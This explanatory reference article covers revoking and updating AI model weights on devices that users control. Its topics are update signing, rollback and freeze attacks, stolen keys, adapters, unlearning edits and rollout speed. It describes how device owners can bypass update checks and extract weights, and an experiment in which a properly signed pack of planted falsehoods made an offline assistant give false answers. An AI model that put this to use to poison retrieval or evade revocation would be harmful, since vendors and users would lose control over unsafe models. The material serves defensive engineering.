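# Revoking and updating AI model weights on devices an attacker may control

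## What revoking or updating a model on someone else's device means

Revoking an AI model means that the company that supplies it withdraws permission to use it. Updating, which is milder and far more common, means that the company replaces one version with another. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do either in an afternoon. Both are harder when the model is on a phone, laptop or factory computer that belongs to someone else, and the owner may want to keep the old version or reverse-engineer it.

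### A model as a file

A trained model has an architecture, the sequence of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and weights, the numbers in those operations that training has set. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone may download. The smaller one has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8-gibibyte file and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as a decent laptop.

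*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains how a model file differs from ordinary software. A program reaches the user as instructions for the processor, whereas a model file holds a description of the layers and the learned numbers, and a separate inference engine does the computing. Few companies write their own engine, since tuning one for every kind of chip is expensive, and most of the engines in common use are open source. The vendor's runtime, the official software that loads the weights and runs the model, therefore often contains an engine that anyone can obtain. Most of the difficulty with revocation arises because anyone who has the file in readable form can usually run the model without the vendor's runtime.

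Vendors still put models on devices for privacy, shorter delays and offline use, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) adds that rules in fields such as healthcare and finance often limit what data may leave the device.

Google supplies a small language model, Gemini Nano, with its Chrome browser. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how its reporter found the model in Chrome's folder on a Mac, in a file named weights.bin of a little over 4 gigabytes. The reporter deleted the folder, and several minutes later the file was back. (Google replied that since February 2026 a setting has let users remove the model for good.) Google therefore controls the file for as long as Chrome manages it, but not a copy that the user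 has saved to a memory stick.

Anthropic was able to disable two cloud models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because customers had only a connection to the weights, which Anthropic could close and reopen. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that barred foreign nationals from both models, and it could comply only by disabling them for every customer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic did so late the same evening and left its other models running. The shutdown took less than seven hours, for a product that Anthropic described as in the hands of hundreds of millions of people. On 1 July, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the company had restored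 global access to Fable 5.

### Three meanings of revocation

People who speak of revoking a model may mean any of three things, and a vendor can do only two of them.

The most modest form of revocation is to stop the official runtime from using the model. Chrome already does this by deleting Gemini Nano when an enterprise policy disables the feature, even in the middle of a session, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). This works because the software on the device still follows instructions from the vendor or the employer.

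A vendor can also cut off the services tied to a model, such as sign-in, later updates, new add-ons, and a larger cloud model that handles hard requests. The effect depends on how much the model relies on those services. Fleshman and Lucas (2026) point out in *Living off the Local Model* that a program calling a remote model needs credentials, which the provider can revoke. A model that runs entirely on the device needs none, so a photo classifier that never contacts a server will keep working after the vendor cuts off its services.

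The most ambitious meaning of revoking a model is deleting every copy of its weights, so that nobody can run it any more. No vendor can do this. OpenAI says that after it releases an open model, determined attackers can retrain it, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor "revoke access". Weights that leak by accident are no easier to recall than weights published on purpose. A vendor may persuade websites to take the file down, which makes it harder to find but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

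The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also defines recall and withdrawal by what a provider attempts. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use. It defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither definition requires the destruction of every copy. Switching off a model on devices that people already own is closer to recall than to withdrawal.

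### Why a vendor would withdraw a model

How much a partial remedy helps depends on what went wrong. The easiest case is a plain safety flaw. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined the small models inside Apple's operating systems. Apple's text-message classifiers labelled eight or nine of the paper's ten test phishing messages as transactional, meaning routine business. The test did not cover whether the messages would have reached an inbox. If Apple replaced those classifiers, the new version would protect the people at risk, ordinary owners with unmodified phones, as soon as it arrived. It would hardly matter that a researcher still had a copy of the old one.

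A bypassed detector is harder to fix. Somebody who has a filter's weights can spend as long as they like searching for inputs it misses, as Guyomard and colleagues did with the sensitive-image detector in SafetyCore, a Google service on Android phones. Replacing the detector helps only to the extent that the new one fails on different inputs. If the new model closely resembles the old one, the extracted copy is still useful for finding inputs that evade it.

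Private data in the weights is a worse problem still. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and attackers can sometimes extract those parts, so *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) treats weights as relevant to privacy in their own right. Stopping the runtime does not protect this data from someone who has already copied the weights.

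If a key is stolen, the vendor may have to withdraw both the key and the models that depend on it. A thief can use a signing key to issue files that devices accept as genuine, or a decryption key to read files that the vendor shipped encrypted. Fleshman and Lucas also found that an intruder who already has access to a computer can misuse the browser's built-in model, which gives a vendor or an employer a reason to switch it off.

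### Signatures and adapters

A device needs a way to tell the vendor's files and instructions from anyone else's, and it usually relies on digital signatures. The vendor uses a private key to compute a short value from the file, and the device checks that value with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the file or signed it with a different key.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that a valid signature shows only that an authorised publisher issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the file is the latest version or that its contents are good. In one experiment, they planted false passages in a small offline assistant's collection of reference documents, then signed the collection with the proper key. The collection passed every check on the device. Of thirty questions the assistant had previously answered correctly, it now answered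 none correctly. A signature also does not prevent copying, since software that does not check for one will run the file anyway.

An update can consist of just an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that changes what a base model does, instead of a whole new model. In the common kind, low-rank adaptation, the base model's weights stay unchanged, and the runtime adds the product BA of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix W. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows hold 64,000 together. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, report an adapter of 17.4 million parameters, or 35 megabytes, for a base model of 1.7 billion parameters. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis rate adapters as individually revocable, but the only remedy they list for full weights is returning to another version.

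The drawback is that an adapter is made for one particular base model. From mid-2025 to June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, Apple changed the model on its devices three or more times, and its documentation ties each adapter to a single version. Even an old adapter that still loads may work badly. When Chen and colleagues tested an update that kept the architecture and changed only the weights, adapters trained on individual users' film tags lost 7.2 percentage points of accuracy, and 23% of the previously correct answers changed.

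Users can therefore lose whatever they have trained on top of a base model when the vendor withdraws it. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Heirloom, which trains a new adapter on the phone to imitate the old personal model. It kept accuracy at the earlier level on the film task, but it has to run the old model once more to collect the answers to imitate. It can't do this if the revocation deletes the old base on arrival, so a vendor with an urgent reason to withdraw a model may have to choose between revoking it quickly and preserving its users' personalisation.

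### Four levels of attacker

So far the device has done what the vendor's software tells it to do. Whether it will depends on who holds it.

An ordinary user can see whatever their account can open, which with Chrome includes the weights file. Where the operating system keeps models in protected folders, or the vendor encrypts them, the user sees less but can still query the model and record its answers. The weakest local attacker that Agyemang and colleagues consider, an app confined to its own sandbox, is in a similar position. It can load the models that the sandbox lets it read, but it cannot change system files.

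An owner with administrator rights can read every model file on the device. On Apple's systems, according to Agyemang and colleagues, those rights alone do not allow changes to the sealed part of the system. A jailbreak, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions on software, makes those changes possible. Encryption gives limited protection against the owner, because the runtime must decrypt the weights to compute with them and the owner can inspect programs as they run. The owner can also set back the clock, block the network connection or alter the runtime so that it ignores the vendor's instructions.

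To keep secrets from a device's administrator, chip makers offer secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. These are hardware-isolated areas meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's operating system. Huang and colleagues describe designs that run the whole model inside an enclave and others that protect only selected layers or weights. Enclaves often support attestation, in which the hardware uses its own key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it runs. A vendor's server can require this statement before releasing a decryption key, and reject a device with altered software.

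An owner with laboratory access can attack the hardware itself. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, summarising an earlier survey of AI on microcontrollers, mention side channels (clues such as timing or power use), direct extraction of memory, and fault injection (disturbing a chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit). A successful attacker may see the enclave's secrets, which can include the key that signs its attestations. Tsiatsikas and colleagues judge that isolation makes attacks harder, but numerous studies have found ways round it.

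A person who only downloads a leaked copy sees all the weights but has no device, runtime or account on which the vendor could act. One successful attacker can supply any number of such people. Sometimes the weights are available without a leak. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 Apple model files they collected, some of them from system images that Apple distributes publicly. The count is slightly too high because their test for raw weights also accepts samples in which every number is the same.

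### The revocation horizon

For people who don't modify the vendor's software, the concern is how long a bad model keeps running. The revocation horizon is the longest time a model can keep running in an unmodified official runtime after the vendor decides to withdraw it. This definition is specific to this reference. If the vendor decides to withdraw the model at time t₀ and device i last runs it at time tᵢ, the horizon is the largest value of tᵢ − t₀ that the design allows on any device.

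The horizon is a maximum, so it can be years even if 99% of a fleet's devices stop within a day. A runtime that needs fresh permission every seven days (a lease) has a horizon of about a week, provided that its clock is right and the vendor stops renewing at once. A runtime that stops only when instructed to has no finite horizon, since some devices may never connect again. The definition covers only unmodified runtimes, so it excludes administrators who have altered the runtime and people who downloaded the model but never had the runtime.

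The shortest reasonable horizon depends on how often honest devices connect. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose five levels, C0 to C4. They present these as their own taxonomy and not a strict scale of connectivity, because C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. They name maritime, industrial and defence settings without assigning them to levels, so the examples in the table are illustrations.

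| Level | Connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband; the model runs wholly or partly in the cloud | A chatbot app that sends each question to a server |
| C1, edge-assisted | The cloud is within reach, but the model runs locally for speed or privacy | A phone assistant that passes only hard requests to the cloud |
| C2, offline-capable | The model runs offline and the device synchronises periodically | A ship's maintenance assistant that updates in port |
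| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection; signed files arrive through controlled channels | A factory network behind a one-way gateway |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks; people carry files in by hand | A defence computer that takes updates from removable media |

The levels describe a deployment as its operator intends it. An owner who switches off a phone's network connection takes it out of C1, and the vendor then receives no signal from the phone, just as it receives none from a ship at sea. If the vendor sets the horizon short enough to stop the model on the disconnected phone, it may also stop the ship's maintenance assistant halfway through a long voyage.

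## How a model update is packaged, signed and protected against rollback

Software on the device has to check an update before the new model runs, whether the update arrives over broadband or on a memory stick carried into an air-gapped room. Engineers developed most of these checks for ordinary software, and two published designs cover them well.

The Update Framework is a specification for any software updater. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The specification doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it works for model weights as well as for programs.

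The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, designed SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) for the firmware of small devices such as sensors. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) lists the attacks that a firmware update must withstand and the piece of information that defeats each one. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a file format based on that list. In September 2026, the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page showed the format in the publication queue, waiting for another document that it cites.

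### From the vendor's build to the device

To replace version 7 of an on-device model with version 8, the vendor first computes a hash of the new weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The vendor puts the hash in a manifest, a small file that also lists the model's size, version number, expiry date and compatible devices. The vendor needs to sign only the manifest, because the device can hash the gigabytes of weights it downloads and compare the result with the signed hash.

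The Update Framework splits this information into four signed files, each with its own keys:

- The root file lists the valid keys for the other three.
- The targets file gives the hash and size of each file on offer.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp file gives the hash of the current snapshot.

An automated process signs the timestamp repeatedly, so the timestamp key must be on a connected server, where an attacker might steal it. The vendor should keep the other three sets of keys offline. An attacker who steals only the timestamp key gains little, since devices still require the other signatures before they install anything.

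The device checks the timestamp first. If it hasn't changed, there is no update and the device stops. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot, the targets file and finally the weights, checking each before moving on. SUIT can do the same job with a single manifest. The device checks the signature, checks that the manifest applies to it, fetches the files, installs them, and verifies what is now installed.

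### What each check stops

The signature and the hash stop anyone who controls the network or a download server from sending the device a forged model. The stated size stops a server from filling the device's storage by sending data without end. Legitimate model updates can run to gigabytes, so the updater needs the exact size to tell when a download is too large.

An attacker who has kept a copy of version 7 doesn't need to forge a signature to reinstall it, because the original signature is still valid. If version 7 has a known flaw, reinstalling it brings the flaw back. To prevent this rollback attack, the device stores the highest version number it has accepted and refuses any update with a lower one.

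Version numbers don't protect a device that never receives notice of a newer version. An attacker who controls the connection can keep replaying old metadata so that the device finds no update. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this an indefinite freeze attack. Expiry dates let the device detect the attack, although the attacker can still block the update. If each day's timestamp metadata is valid for one day, a replayed copy expires within a day, and the updater then stops and reports a possible freeze.

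It is easier for an attacker to install a flawed old version on a device that has been offline for a long time. Say a ship's computer still has version 3, the current version is 8, and version 6 has a serious flaw. An attacker can offer version 6, which the computer will accept because 6 is higher than 3. An expiry date on version 6 would prevent this, but only if the computer's clock is right. RFC 9124 suggests showing the date to the user, who usually knows what day it is. If the user is the attacker, it suggests an online check such as a trusted time server, which a ship without a connection cannot reach.

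These expiry dates don't switch off a model that is already installed. The Update Framework delivers a verified file but doesn't control how the application then uses it. An updater could report a freeze every day for a year while version 7 kept answering questions. Stopping the model requires a lease that the runtime enforces. RFC 9124 also advises against putting an expiry date on the last firmware a company issues for a product, so a vendor that tried to retire old models by letting their manifests expire would be going against that advice.

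Another danger is mixing versions of parts that must match, such as an adapter and its base model. The snapshot file lets the device reject metadata that the vendor never published together, such as June's entry for the base model with March's entry for the adapter. SUIT manifests identify the vendor and the class of device, so that a device refuses genuine firmware meant for a different product. If an update contains only the differences from an earlier version, the manifest must also include that version's hash, since applying the differences to the wrong file could break the model.

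The last step is switching to the new version. A device with enough storage can keep two slots, write version 8 into the idle one, verify it there, and only then switch to it, so a power cut partway through leaves version 7 intact. An attacker with access to the device could still swap the file between the check and its use. RFC 9124 therefore recommends that the device verify its firmware again each time it starts.

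### Stolen keys

These protections depend on the signing keys. The Update Framework is designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes steal a key, so a vendor can require several signatures, such as three out of five, before devices accept a file. To revoke a stolen key, the vendor publishes a new root file that omits it. When the root keys change, the new file needs the required number of signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. A device that has been offline for three years downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before.

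The device keeps trusting the stolen key until the new root file arrives. An attacker who controls the download server can withhold that file until the root file already on the device expires. If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, the specification advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines and replacing the keys by some other means.

Tamper-resistant hardware only partly protects a signing key. RFC 9124 gives the example of a signing server that keeps its key in such hardware. An intruder who takes over the server can have the hardware sign anything, even without seeing the key.

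### What the vendor can send

The same packaging works for very different contents. The table is based mainly on a comparison by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, with a row added for edits.

| Contents | Size | What the vendor can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Gigabytes | The whole version, by moving devices to another one |
| Adapter | Megabytes | One adapter at a time; the base model stays |
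| Edit that removes learned material | The same as the adapter or weights it changes | One body of learned material; the rest of the training stays |
| Document pack | Grows with the documents | One pack at a time; the model stays |

A document pack is a collection of texts with a search index, which an assistant consults before it answers. People can read the texts before approving them, which they can't usefully do with weights. But a pack supplies knowledge, not skills, so it can't repair a model that reasons badly or fails to spot phishing.

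Editing the weights is the newest option. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, considers a model trained in three stages. It learns general skills, then private facts, and then, in safety training, learns to refuse questions connected with those facts. The vendor later has to withdraw the facts. The simplest edit subtracts the second stage's change to the weights, Δ, from the finished model. This falls short because safety training has since altered that change.

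In symbols, let θ be the weights after the first stage, and let T(x) be the result of running the safety training on weights x. The shipped model is T(θ + Δ). The vendor wants T(θ), a model with the same safety training that never saw the facts. For small Δ, the gap between the two is approximately T′(θ)Δ, where T′ is the derivative of T, and this generally differs from Δ. Sweeney estimates the gap by running the safety training once more, from θ − Δ, and halving the difference between the two results:

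J = [T(θ + Δ) − T(θ − Δ)] / 2

The edited model is T(θ + Δ) − λΔ − γ(J − Δ). When λ and γ are both 1, this subtracts exactly J. The method tests 24 combinations of λ and γ on validation data and uses the best one.

Sweeney ran 60 trials on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using random codes as the private facts. The edit preserved more of the refusal behaviour than simple subtraction in all 60. On a scale where 0 is the shipped model and 1 is the model that never saw the facts, the average gain was between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the model. Both methods made the codes almost impossible to tell from decoys (a score of about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The edit also did better in all 70 further trials with fresh data, ten of them on a model of 8 billion parameters.

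The result is convincing within its scope, but it is less clear why a vendor would need the method. A vendor that can run the safety training from θ − Δ could instead run it from θ, with about as much compute, and get the target model. Sweeney argues that editing preserves characteristics of the shipped model, such as the effects of its data ordering and its fit with later steps in the pipeline. That would matter most for a model that had gone through several more rounds of training, but Sweeney leaves repeated safety training for future work.

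Anyone who saved the old adapter still has the facts after an edit, however the edit is tuned. They can also subtract the new adapter from the old one to isolate what the vendor wanted to remove. Sweeney lists deliberate extraction of this kind of material as an open problem.

### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how much the extra checks add to a signature. They used document packs, not weights, as the updates and ran the test on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. One verifier checked only the file hashes and whether any trusted key had signed the manifest. A layered verifier also checked the version number, the expiry date, whether the vendor had revoked the key, and whether the pack suited the model that builds the search index.

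The simple verifier stopped three of the nine attacks: an unknown signing key, an altered passage and an index from a different build. It accepted the other six:

- an older pack
- the current pack issued again
- an expired pack
- a pack made for a different indexing model
- a pack signed with a revoked key
- a pack signed with a revoked key whose manifest named the current key instead

The layered verifier rejected all nine and accepted a valid new pack.

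The last attack on the list exploits a mistake in the first version of the layered verifier. That version accepted a signature from any key in its store, including the revoked one, and then separately checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. A thief could sign with the revoked key, name the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw on review, and the corrected verifier tries only the key named in the manifest. Product teams will probably make the same mistake, since people studying revocation did.

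A faulty rollback check can also block good updates. Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2888* describes a flaw in tough, a library that implements The Update Framework. When tough encountered a rollback, it cached the wrong timestamp data, which could make the next update fail until someone cleared the cache.

The layered checks took a median of 4.55 milliseconds, barely longer than the simple verifier's 4.53. Checking model weights would take longer because the device has to hash the whole file. The index for the experiment's 950 passages is roughly 4 megabytes, at 1,024 four-byte numbers per passage. A 4-gigabyte model is a thousand times larger, so hashing it at the same speed would take several seconds. That delay matters little during an update, but users might notice it if the device repeated the check every time it loaded the model.

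The experiment also made three assumptions that an attacker who owns the device would target first: that the attacker cannot reset the stored version number, that the device receives authentic notice of revoked keys, and that it activates exactly the bytes it has checked.

Neither verifier could reject the pack of planted falsehoods, because it was properly signed, newer than the installed pack, unexpired and compatible. The assistant gave the planted answer to 14 of the 30 targeted questions and declined to answer 15. Two further tests compared its answers with the retrieved passages and caught one of the 14, as expected when the passages themselves are false. The vendor has to catch false content before signing the pack.

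### Hardware counters and the need to go back

A stored version number is useful only if nobody can lower it. If the number is in an ordinary file, someone can lower it by restoring an old backup of the device's storage. The saved state of a secure enclave can have the same weakness. Some chips therefore provide counters that only go up. One method uses tiny fuses that software can burn but never restore, and each burnt fuse raises the lowest version the device will accept. Another keeps the number in a small protected memory that accepts only authenticated changes.

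A counter that can't be lowered causes problems when an update fails. If version 8 crashes on some phones whose counters already stand at 8, those phones will refuse version 7 and have no working model. The SUIT draft by Moran and colleagues lets a device fall back to the next most recent valid manifest when the latest one fails, if the application's policy allows it, but notes that secure enclaves may need to refuse to start instead. A device can also wait to raise its counter until the new version has run well for a while, but it remains open to rollback until then.

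Android's AICore service downloads and updates the language model Gemini Nano on behalf of apps, according to Google. During an update, the phone keeps both the old and new models for up to three days, as Google's *About Android AICore* explains. 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage* quotes the reason, which is that the phone can revert at once if the new version fails, without downloading gigabytes again. Keeping both models takes more storage, and Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage* mentions users who found the service taking up as much as 11 gigabytes.

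Keeping the old model for three days is a sensible precaution against a faulty new one, but if the old model is being withdrawn because it is unsafe, the delay leaves it on the phone and ready to run for up to three more days. In urgent cases, a vendor could delete the old version immediately and accept that some users will lose the feature if the new one fails.

The vendor can also restore older weights by releasing them under a new version number. The number belongs to the manifest and not to the weights, so if version 6 was safe, the vendor can sign a version 9 that contains the same weights, and devices will accept it as new. Devices have to connect again to get it, so this is a poor remedy for those without a connection, such as on a ship at sea.

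Hardware counters that can only increase make it harder to recover from what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. In this attack, a thief who briefly controls the vendor's keys publishes metadata with an enormous version number, so that devices mistake every later genuine update for a rollback. The framework's remedy is for devices to delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files once the vendor has replaced the keys, which resets the version numbers. This remedy fails if the device has already copied the false number into a hardware counter, because the counter can't be reset.

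### What an owner can skip

These designs are meant to protect against outsiders. The Update Framework assumes an attacker who can answer the device's requests, either by intercepting traffic or by taking over a download server. RFC 9124 covers the delivery of updates and explicitly excludes threats from physical access. It also treats some vendors' updates as a threat to the owner. If a manufacturer removes a feature without the owner's approval, RFC 9124 classes that as an elevation of privilege, the same category as an attacker installing old firmware. Forcing the withdrawal of a model that the owner wants to keep fits the description of such a feature removal rather well.

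An owner who controls the software can get round the checks by replacing the trusted root keys with their own, restoring an old version number from a backup, or altering the updater to ignore a failed check. A hardware counter stops them from restoring an old version number, and a locked phone that verifies its whole operating system at startup makes the other two attacks much harder. But these protections apply only to the official software, and anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run them without it.

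## How quickly updates reach devices

Most owners do not tamper with the updater, so how long a withdrawn model keeps running on their devices depends on five delays. The vendor has to build and test a replacement, and it usually releases the new version to a few devices before the rest. Each device then has to check for updates, download the new model and switch to it.

### Where the time goes

A vendor can take weeks to release an update. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives the planned dates for Chrome 153, the first version on the shorter cycle. Google would split the version's code off from ongoing development on 17 August 2026 and send it to beta testers two days later. A first group of ordinary users would get it on 26 August. General release would begin on 8 September, 22 days after the split and 13 days after the first group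 got it. For Chrome 148, Google (2026) described the first group as "a small percentage of users".

Chrome also issues security updates every week, but they don't reach everyone at once. When an update to Chrome 155 fixed a critical flaw in autumn 2026, Google said the update would roll out "over the coming days/weeks".

Gradual release lets the vendor stop a faulty version before most people have it. But when the vendor urgently needs to withdraw a dangerous model, gradual release leaves that model on devices for longer, as does the old copy that AICore keeps on Android phones for three days. The vendor can avoid the wait by deleting the old model before a replacement is ready.

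Some updates take effect only after the device restarts. Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Hotpatch Security Updates by Default in Windows Autopatch* reports Microsoft's estimate that waiting for restarts delays Windows security updates by three to five days in many companies.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Chrome usually downloads Gemini Nano when a web page first calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions, such as the summariser. According to Google, Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the computer's speed, then uses the result to choose between a variant with about 4 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion. If there is no suitable graphics chip, Chrome runs the model on the main processor. Computers that are too weak get no model. Google may therefore have to replace more than one file to withdraw a version of Gemini Nano.

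Once the model is installed, Chrome checks for a new base model each time the browser starts and for new adapters every day. Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks could receive a new adapter on the first day but a new base model only after the next restart. A fix will probably reach such users sooner if it can be made with an adapter.

Chrome downloads the whole base model for every update. Google says this is because the weights can differ greatly between versions, and computing and applying the differences in such large files can be slow. A 4-gigabyte file takes about 53 minutes to download at 10 megabits per second. Chrome keeps using the old model during the download, then swaps in the new one without a restart. New requests then go to the new model, but a request running during the swap may fail.

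Some computers that are online every day may still miss updates. According to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models* (Kerns, 2026), Google requires about 20 gigabytes of free space, an unmetered connection and "sufficient" performance before Chrome downloads a model. The same conditions apply to updates, except that Chrome waives the initial disk-space check if a model is already installed. A laptop that connects only through a phone with a data cap may therefore keep the old model while its owner browses as usual.

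Chrome's deletion rules can remove some of these stale copies without the vendor doing anything. Chrome deletes the model when free disk space falls below a threshold, or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting other conditions, which may include using the AI functions. It deletes the adapters after a further 30 days. Chrome does not download the model again until a page or app requests it.

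Google says only that it releases new versions of Gemini Nano regularly. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff recorded a fresh download on 24 April 2026 with the version number 2025.8.8.1141 (*Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, That Privacy Guy). If the first three numbers are a date, Chrome was still delivering a model more than eight months old. A fully updated device can still have an old model if the vendor has not released a newer one.

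### Phi Silica in Windows

Microsoft supplies its small language model, Phi Silica, to Copilot+ PCs, which have a separate processor for AI. Microsoft's release history lists new versions on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025, gaps of 33 and 29 days.

The pace was similar in early 2026. Microsoft (2026) released updates for PCs with Intel chips on Windows versions 24H2 and 25H2 in January, February, April and May. The April update replaced a different one from February's (Microsoft's *KB5090934*, 2026), so there was at least one more between them. The August release, version 1.2608.951.0, likewise replaced an update later than May's.

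These releases do not reach every PC at the same time. Microsoft makes separate packages for Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips, and their versions can differ. In January 2026, Intel PCs received version 1.2511.1326.0, while AMD PCs received version 1.2601.1268.0 (Microsoft, 2026). The second part of each version number looks like a year and month, which would make the Intel version two months older.

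When an update arrives also depends on the version of Windows. Intel PCs on 24H2 and 25H2 received version 1.2604.515.0 in April, but Microsoft (2026) did not release it for Windows 26H1 until May. AMD PCs on 26H1 received the May version in June and then had no update until August, according to Microsoft's *KB5124892* (2026). If Microsoft had to withdraw a version everywhere, the slowest of these packages would determine how long it took.

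Windows Update installs new versions of Phi Silica automatically, but only on PCs that already have the latest cumulative update for Windows (Microsoft, *KB5124880*, 2026). Someone who pauses Windows updates to avoid a restart therefore also keeps the old model. Support for the Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 24H2 ends on 13 October 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*. PCs that stay on 24H2 after that will probably stop receiving model updates too, even if they are online.

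Bundling AI models with Windows updates helps offline PCs, because one file can carry both to a disconnected machine. According to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026), the update packages that administrators can download for manual installation include the models by default. These packages have grown to 4 or 5 gigabytes, from less than 800 megabytes before Copilot+ PCs.

### A simple model of the spread

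A short formula shows how these delays add up across a fleet. Suppose that a share q of devices never connects, and that the others check for updates at random times, at an average rate of λ checks per day. Suppose also that each device installs the new version as soon as it checks. On any given day, the number of connecting devices that still have the old version then falls at a rate proportional to that number, which gives exponential decay. After t days, the share of all devices on the old version is

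S(t) = q + (1 − q)e^(−λt)

If 5% of a fleet of 10 million devices never connect (q = 0.05) and the rest check for updates every three days on average (λ = 1/3), about 921,000 of the connecting devices still have the old version after 7 days. Adding the 500,000 that never connect gives 1.42 million, or 14.2% of the fleet. After 30 days, only about 430 connecting devices still have the old version, but so do the 500,000 that never connect, so the total is 5.0% of the fleet.

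The table compares this fleet with one whose devices check twice as often.

| Days since release | Still on the old version, λ = 1/3 | Still on the old version, λ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 7 | 14.2% | 5.9% |
| 14 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Checking twice as often more than halves the number of old copies after a week but makes almost no difference after a month. Faster updating shrinks the second term of the formula, (1 − q)e^(−λt), but not the first term, q, which is the offline tail. Reducing the offline tail requires either visiting the devices or using a rule that works without a connection, such as a lease.

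A staged release delays updates even for devices that check often. Chrome 153 reached general release 13 days after it went to its first group. With λ = 1/3, nearly 99% of connecting devices would check for updates at least once in that time, but those not yet offered the update would keep the old version. If most devices have to wait the full 13 days, a vendor in a hurry would gain more from shortening the staged release than from making devices check more often.

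The formula uses the same λ for every connecting device, so it underestimates how long slower devices take to update. If half of the devices check for updates daily and half monthly, almost all of the daily group will have updated within a week, but 37% of the monthly group will still have the old version after 30 days. On a graph, those slow devices look much like ones that never connect.

### What measured curves show

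No vendor appears to publish an adoption curve for its model files. That Privacy Guy notes that Google does not disclose how many devices receive Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's release history gives dates but no installation figures. Google's browser release notes describe gradual rollouts but do not give the share of users who have updated. The closest evidence comes from security patches, phone operating systems and software for running models locally.

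Of the rollouts covered here, the fastest was on the computers that Microsoft manages for its own staff. Microsoft reports that with hotpatching, which applies a security fix without a restart, 81% of enrolled devices had the monthly patch within 24 hours and 90% had it within five days. Before that, the company had needed up to nine months to reach 95%. Because the targets differ, these results don't show exactly how much faster hotpatching is. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, says that removing the wait for a restart can halve the time organisations take to reach 90%.

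The formula matches Microsoft's two figures if λ is about 2.3 per day and q is about 10%. Some values of λ and q will fit any two such figures, so the match does not confirm the formula. The 10% probably includes many computers that connect slowly rather than never, which would be consistent with the months it used to take to reach 95%. Home computers may well do worse, because they have no IT department to follow up with their owners.

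Phone owners take much longer to install a new operating system. On 7 June 2026, almost nine months after Apple released iOS 26, 79% of the iPhones that used the App Store had it installed, according to Apple figures reported in MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Among iPhones introduced in the previous four years, the share was 86%. The figures for iOS 18 a year earlier were 82% and 88%.

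The other 21% of iPhones had been online, since they used the App Store that day. Some were too old for iOS 26, and the owners of others had chosen not to install it. Apple makes it fairly easy to stay on the older system. According to 9to5Mac, Apple released iOS 18.7 alongside iOS 26 and later issued security fixes for people who hadn't upgraded. In the formula, q therefore has to include devices that can't run an update and devices whose owners refuse it. Apple's count leaves out phones that did not use the App Store that day, so it doesn't show how many phones are offline.

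A new model file would probably spread faster than iOS 26 did. A major iOS release changes how the phone looks and works, so people have a reason to put it off. Few would notice new weights in a text summariser. Apple also adds to the delay. It released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 but did not make it the main update offered to iOS 26 users until 8 October.

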